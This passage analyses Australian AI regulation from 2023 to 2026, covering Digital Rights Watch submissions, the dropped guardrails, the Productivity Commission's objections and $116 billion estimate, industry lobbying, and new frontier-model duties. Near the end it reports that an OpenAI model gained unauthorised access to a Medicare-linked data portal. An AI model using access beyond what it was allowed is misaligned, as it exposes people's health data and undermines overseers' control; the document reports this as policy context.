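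The industry groups' position in the 2023 consultation was closest to sector-by-sector amendment. Their concern about duplication was reasonable, since banks and medical device makers already had detailed obligations. An AI Act with clear exemptions would have dealt with much of that concern. It was also the only one of the three options that would reliably have bound the company that made the rental software.

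### DRW's reply in October 2024

DRW replied on 7 October, listing its chair, Elizabeth O'Shea, as the contact, not Floreani. The reply is easy to confuse with the May submission, which does name Floreani and which DRW posted on its website the same day. Digital Rights Watch's *Review of AI and Australian Consumer Law 2024* (2024), a submission to the Treasury that November, describes DRW as "broadly supportive" of the guardrails and includes the October reply as an attachment.

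Several passages came from the 2023 submission, for which Floreani was the contact:

- Both call AI a "slippery concept" and warn that defining it may make laws difficult to draft.
- Both say that robust privacy regulation can "go a long way" towards reducing privacy harms from AI.
- In 2023 DRW dismissed voluntary ethics principles as statements that executives are "encouraged to think about, but not much else". In October it said the same of the guardrails, unless the government added enforcement and an early assessment of whether to allow a tool.
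- Both describe their target as "not sufficient" as a strategy for governing AI.

The repetition shows that DRW's position was stable, but it is not evidence of what Floreani thought of the guardrails. DRW also left some of the older material out of the reply, including the call for a Human Rights Act and the attack on talk of existential risk.

The criticism of voluntary principles fits the guardrails less well, because the government was proposing to make them law. DRW argued that it could not judge their value without knowing the penalties and who would impose them. This was fair, since the plan named no penalties, but the department had said that enforcement would depend on the legal option it chose. DRW supported an AI Act largely for this reason. It thought amending laws sector by sector risked being "functionally equivalent to inaction".

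DRW's most important objection was that a company could follow every guardrail and still sell something that should not exist. It wanted an early assessment of whether anyone should build or use a given tool. The guardrails contained a weak version of this, since the department said an organisation might find risks so severe that it should reconsider deployment. But the organisation would make that decision itself, usually with a financial reason to go ahead. In the rental example, the maker would have to check whether its scores were fair, but nobody independent would assess whether agents should score tenants at all.

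DRW also asked the government to follow "the lead of the EU" and include bans in the law from the start. The bans would cover manipulative systems, systems that infer sensitive characteristics such as sexual orientation, real-time facial recognition in public places, AI weapons, and uses that pose a high risk to human rights, "such as in healthcare, education, and policing".

This overstated what the EU had done. The EU bans some manipulative systems and some uses of biometric data, but it generally allows high-risk AI in health, education and policing under strict conditions, and its Act does not cover military AI. DRW's last category was also too broad to work. The department had proposed applying the guardrails to systems that posed a risk to human rights, whereas DRW wanted to ban systems where that risk was high, which could have left few systems for the guardrails to cover. A shorter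 list would have been easier to defend. In 2021, for example, the Australian Human Rights Commission had recommended a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and where the risk to human rights was high.

DRW's request for a wider definition of AI was more practical. It wanted the guardrails to cover simpler automated systems because they can do similar damage. Robodebt, DRW's main Australian example since 2022, averaged people's incomes, and a law limited to systems that "infer" their outputs might not have covered it. The government was preparing separate rules for its own automated decisions, but those would not apply to a letting agent who used a simple points formula.

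In November DRW turned to products that the guardrails would not cover. It told the Treasury that consumer law could provide basic protection from low- and medium-risk AI if Parliament created a new category of "digital goods" with guarantees of quality and at least three years of security updates. It also suggested making it easier for people to prove that a faulty AI product had harmed them, and extending liability to psychological injury. These changes would have given people a remedy against some of the "low-risk" systems that had worried DRW in 2023, but would not have helped rental applicants, who do not buy the software.

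## How the guardrails were dropped and what replaced them, 2025 to 2026

The government never turned the guardrails into a bill. In May 2025, after Labor won a second term, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry and science minister. The proposal rested on two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, but the legal researcher Henry Fraser (2026) writes in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that it "evaporated" when Husic left. However, in June officials were still telling the new ministers that the government was considering how to regulate high-risk AI.

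In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report that urged ministers to pause the guardrails. It wanted technology-specific rules only "as a last resort", as quoted in Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. The timing helped opponents of new law, because the treasurer was about to hold a roundtable on economic reform. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported that by 20 August the government was moving to drop the idea of an AI Act, and that Labor's parliamentarians had split over it.

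The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the decision official on 2 December 2025 in its *National AI Plan* (2025). Under the plan, established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each agency and regulator would be responsible for its own area. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal". In September 2024 the same department had argued that existing laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. Fraser complained that the government never acknowledged the contradiction. The government did promise that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

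### The case for finding gaps first

The final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) sets out the argument against the guardrails most fully. It is dated 10 December, eight days after the plan, so only the interim version could have influenced the decision.

Under the Commission's method, an agency that knows the field first asks how people are using AI there and how much risk of harm this adds compared with the same activity without AI. It then checks whether existing law covers the added risk, or could with better guidance or enforcement. If not, the government should amend that law or write a new one that applies regardless of the technology used. It should write a law specific to AI only if those options are impractical or inadequate.

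A law against discrimination in hiring applies whether the employer uses AI, a spreadsheet or personal judgement, and it will still apply when the technology changes. The Productivity Commission gave the successful example of a 2024 law that made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.

This reasoning partly fits DRW's position, since a technology-neutral law would also cover simple automated systems such as Robodebt. But Robodebt also shows the risk of relying on existing law, because the scheme ran for years even though the debts were already unlawful.

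The Commission thought the guardrails reasonable as voluntary guidance, but it had three objections to making them compulsory:

- They covered all high-risk uses without first considering what existing or technology-neutral law could do.
- They would have treated general-purpose models above an unspecified threshold as high-risk, which could include common tools such as ChatGPT.
- They regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, not outcomes, and so might duplicate rules in areas such as medical devices without preventing more harm.

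The first objection is overstated. One of the department's three legal options was to amend existing laws sector by sector, and its proposed AI Act could have exempted sectors with equally strong rules. The second is fairer because the proposed definition was very broad, although the department had asked whether to narrow it.

The third objection is the most serious, and the best reply is that laws about outcomes need evidence, which duties to test systems and keep records produce. As DRW had told the Senate, people cannot sue over harm they cannot see. The ADM+S Centre similarly told the Productivity Commission that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are very hard to apply without an overarching law. The Commission answered that this "is not true for all laws". That is correct, but it supports exemptions for well-regulated sectors better than having no general duties.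 The Commission itself listed difficulty in establishing liability as one of the gaps AI can create.

It also accepted that some technologies need their own rules, and gave the safety standards for imported motor vehicles as an example. DRW had made a similar comparison with cars in 2023. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI is one of those technologies, and about what the government should do while it finds out.

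### Whether the reviews could keep up

The Productivity Commission wanted the reviews of existing law finished urgently but set no deadline. The government's 2024–25 Budget had allocated just under $40 million over five years for work on safe and responsible AI, including clarifying existing laws. By December 2025 the Commission could name three completed reviews, covering health, medical products and consumer law. In the National AI Plan, published that month, the department described the health review as still under way. The medical products review, which the Commission recommended as a template, found that the law was "largely appropriate" but that many points needed further study.

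The Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, proposed a compromise in which the government would quickly carry out a high-level review and reform of priority laws while work on the guardrails continued. The Commission replied that the government would then be designing guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other laws. This is a real drawback, but a government can amend a law later. Reviewing first makes sense only if somebody completes the reviews and acts on them.

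Business groups also told the Commission that uncertainty was delaying investment. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect, and the accounting software company MYOB wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails. Passing a clear law could have ended that uncertainty just as well as dropping the proposal did. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but also thought an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

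DRW opposed the delay. In its final report, the Commission cited 10 submissions from business and industry groups that wanted to wait and 14 from participants who disagreed, including DRW, Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Australian Council of Trade Unions. After the plan's release, Electronic Frontiers Australia said the plan put business opportunities ahead of public safety and digital rights, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights* (2025). This criticism can be mistaken for DRW's because the two groups have similar aims. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reported that DIGI, which represents digital platforms, welcomed the plan, while the Greens called it a betrayal.

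Floreani's view of the reversal is unclear. They had probably left DRW by then, so the charity's 2025 submission is not evidence of their view.

### How the Commission reached $116 billion

The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to Australia's GDP over the next decade. It used a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the productivity gain in that activity. The result is a gain in multifactor productivity, which means more output from the same labour and capital. The Commission changed two of Acemoglu's assumptions.

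| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The 70% is an average. The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve systems built for one firm, which would be profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would involve ready-made products, which would be profitable for 90%. It thought Acemoglu's figure was too low because computing costs were falling quickly and most firms would not need to build their own system.

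Both estimates assume that AI saves 21.5% of the labour in affected tasks. Labour receives about 53% of income in Australia, so saving labour alone gives a productivity gain of 11.4%. But if eight programmers can do the work of ten, their employer also needs fewer laptops and less office space. Saving labour and capital together gives the full 21.5%. The Commission assumed that half of uses would save labour alone and half would save both, which gives 16.4%.

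Dividing 2.3% by labour's share of income gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. In an economy of about $2.7 trillion, that is worth $116 billion, or $4,400 per person. The dollar figure is best understood as extra output each year by the end of the decade, not a total for all ten years. A productivity gain of 0.5%, close to Acemoglu's figure, would give only $26 billion.

This is a fairly cautious estimate of what AI might do. Most of the other studies the Commission reviewed predicted more, and much of the evidence on time savings came from older, weaker models. But the estimate depends heavily on the two half-and-half splits, which are assumptions.

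The figure is little help in judging the guardrails, because it compares an economy with AI to one without it. The Commission acknowledged that it had not been able to estimate the benefits of AI policy reform directly. If the guardrails had permanently reduced AI use by a twentieth, the same method would give a cost of about $6 billion a year. But they would have produced a gain if they had led people to trust and use AI more, as the government once argued they would. The Commission did not estimate either effect, or the value of any harm the guardrails might have prevented.

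The Productivity Commission's closest evidence on the cost of regulation came from studies of the EU's GDPR. They found that European firms cut data storage by 26% relative to American ones, that technology venture investment fell by 24%, and that half as many new apps entered the market. These findings matter for DRW, which wanted to rely heavily on privacy law to regulate AI, because they suggest that strong privacy law imposes costs on business. But the studies don't measure what people gain from better privacy, and reducing data storage is partly what a privacy law is for. The Commission also noted that most of the evidence is short-term.

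### The evidence of industry influence

In February 2026 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its *Meeting Brief* (2026) under freedom of information law. The brief shows what officials thought of the argument for finding gaps first. It prepared Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, to meet two leaders of the Tech Council of Australia, the technology industry's main lobby group: its chair, Scott Farquhar, who co-founded the software company Atlassian, and its chief executive, Damian Kassabgi. The brief is headed 5 May 2025, but an official cleared it on 3 June and it refers to a meeting on 13 May as past, so the ministers probably met the Tech Council in June.

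Officials told the ministers that the Tech Council considered existing regulation sufficient, and that industry groups expected the government to identify gaps before it considered reform. They called this argument "a tactic to delay consideration of regulatory reform." They thought existing law was a confusing patchwork that itself stifled innovation and left consumers and courts to deal with harms afterwards.

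The brief also lists four meetings or roundtables that the Tech Council attended between January and March 2025, two of them with ministers. So the industry had good access to government, and six months later the government adopted a position much closer to the Tech Council's than to its own officials'.

But a brief is written before a meeting, so it does not record what anyone said there or whether the ministers were persuaded. The earlier meetings whose subjects it lists were about AI capability, skills and data centres, not guardrails. The officials' remark about a "tactic" is an opinion about motive, and an argument that suits a lobby group may still be right. The Tech Council of Australia had made a similar case openly to the New South Wales parliament, recommending reform where there were "genuine gaps", and the Productivity Commission reached its view through a public inquiry. Lobbying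 probably helped, but a new minister and a government preoccupied with productivity could also explain the decision.

Floreani's 2023 warning about regulatory capture, which accompanied a criticism of AI hype, only partly fits the events of 2025. Floreani was right to worry about industry power, but that power did not depend on fear of AI. By 2025 the industry was arguing that AI was ordinary enough for existing law to cover, and the result was no new rules.

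### The AI Safety Institute and the expert body

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, shortly before the plan. The institute tests advanced models, shares information about risks and advises ministers and regulators. It covers "upstream" risks, which come from how a model works and what it can do, and "downstream" harms to people from its use. DRW had criticised the 2023 risk table for confusing the two.

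The institute has no enforcement role, and existing regulators remain responsible for applying the law. Its budget is $29.9 million over four years, which Fraser considers far too little for its range of work. The ministers Rowland, Wells and colleagues report in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that by July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier systems and had completed a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents interacting.

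In February 2026 the government also scrapped a planned expert advisory body, with little explanation, after spending 15 months and $200,000 on convening it, according to Fraser. This removed a possible source of outside advice just as the government was relying on its agencies to notice gaps in the law.

### From data centres to binding rules for frontier AI

The government's first firm demands of 2026 concerned infrastructure. In March it published expectations for large data centres, which used about 2% of the electricity on Australia's main grid in 2024. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said these would become part of a mandatory set of Australian AI Standards. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), operators would have to support new power supplies without passing the cost to consumers, generate more energy than they use, pay for grid connections and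 extra water infrastructure, and minimise their water use. Albanese also promised stronger protection for artists whose work companies use to train AI, and set up an Office of AI in his department.

The speech reversed the earlier policy, as the law firm said, in that the government now wanted a law about AI. But the most detailed duties concerned electricity and water, and would not have helped someone an automated system had treated unfairly.

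Five days later, ministers listed five safety priorities: a digital duty of care for AI companies, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Fraser pointed out that most of these were old commitments. The duty of care was the most promising because it could make companies prevent foreseeable harm across many uses of AI, but the government had first promised it in late 2024.

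On 20 August Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reported. The committee partly met DRW's 2023 request for a joint committee on digital affairs, though it was temporary and had a narrower scope.

The debate changed in September, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

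On 10 November Albanese announced binding duties for companies that develop the most advanced models, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security at every stage of development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government had not yet introduced a bill, but Mills expected one in early 2027 (*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026). The joint committee released its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

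These duties would restore part of the 2024 proposal, which also covered general-purpose models. They would give DRW the regulator and penalties it wanted, but only for a few developers. Letting agents who use ranking software would have no new duties, and neither would the companies that sell it, unless those companies also build frontier models.

These events partly support and partly weaken DRW's claim that catastrophic risk is a distraction. The government is regulating frontier models before high-risk everyday uses, which is roughly the order DRW feared. But it acted because of a real incident, not "speculative fiction", and an AI system that breaks into a government health portal is also a privacy problem. OpenAI's support for incident reporting could be an attempt to shape the rules, but a company that controlled them probably wouldn't choose independent evaluation and penalties.

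### Privacy, automated decisions and human rights

Parliament has passed some of the privacy reform that DRW wanted. Under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, new rules on automated decisions start on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make, and what personal information it uses. The rules cover simple programs as well as AI, as DRW had wanted for the guardrails. But they do not give people a right to opt out, to have a particular decision reviewed or to have it explained. They also require less than the proposed guardrail on telling people when AI informs decisions about them. The 2024 Act kept the Privacy Act's exemption for most small businesses.

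A second round of privacy reform is still at the consultation stage, although the attorney-general has called the current law "not fit for the digital age", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan*. The Productivity Commission proposed a general duty to handle personal information in a way that is "fair and reasonable", which would eventually replace the Privacy Act's existing principles. This proposal is in tension with the commission's warning, in its advice on AI, that new and untested overarching rules tend to increase uncertainty.

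In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended reform of automated decision-making by federal agencies. Three years later, Rowland and colleagues were still promising to develop a framework for it. Their priorities did not include a federal Human Rights Act, which had been DRW's first demand in 2023, even though a parliamentary committee had recommended one in May 2024.

### The delay in Europe

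The EU has meanwhile delayed the AI Act duties that the guardrails most resembled, those for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until they apply, one of DRW's reasons for following the EU, consistency for companies that operate in several countries, is weaker. The Productivity Commission had also found little international agreement to follow. Countries and American states with broad AI laws accounted for about 35% of the GDP of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while those with no AI law in place accounted for 49%.

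The delay does not affect the EU Act's original bans, which have applied since February 2025 and were the part DRW most wanted Australia to copy in October 2024. The EU has also kept its high-risk duties and set new dates for them, whereas Australia has no date for comparable duties on hiring, housing or credit.
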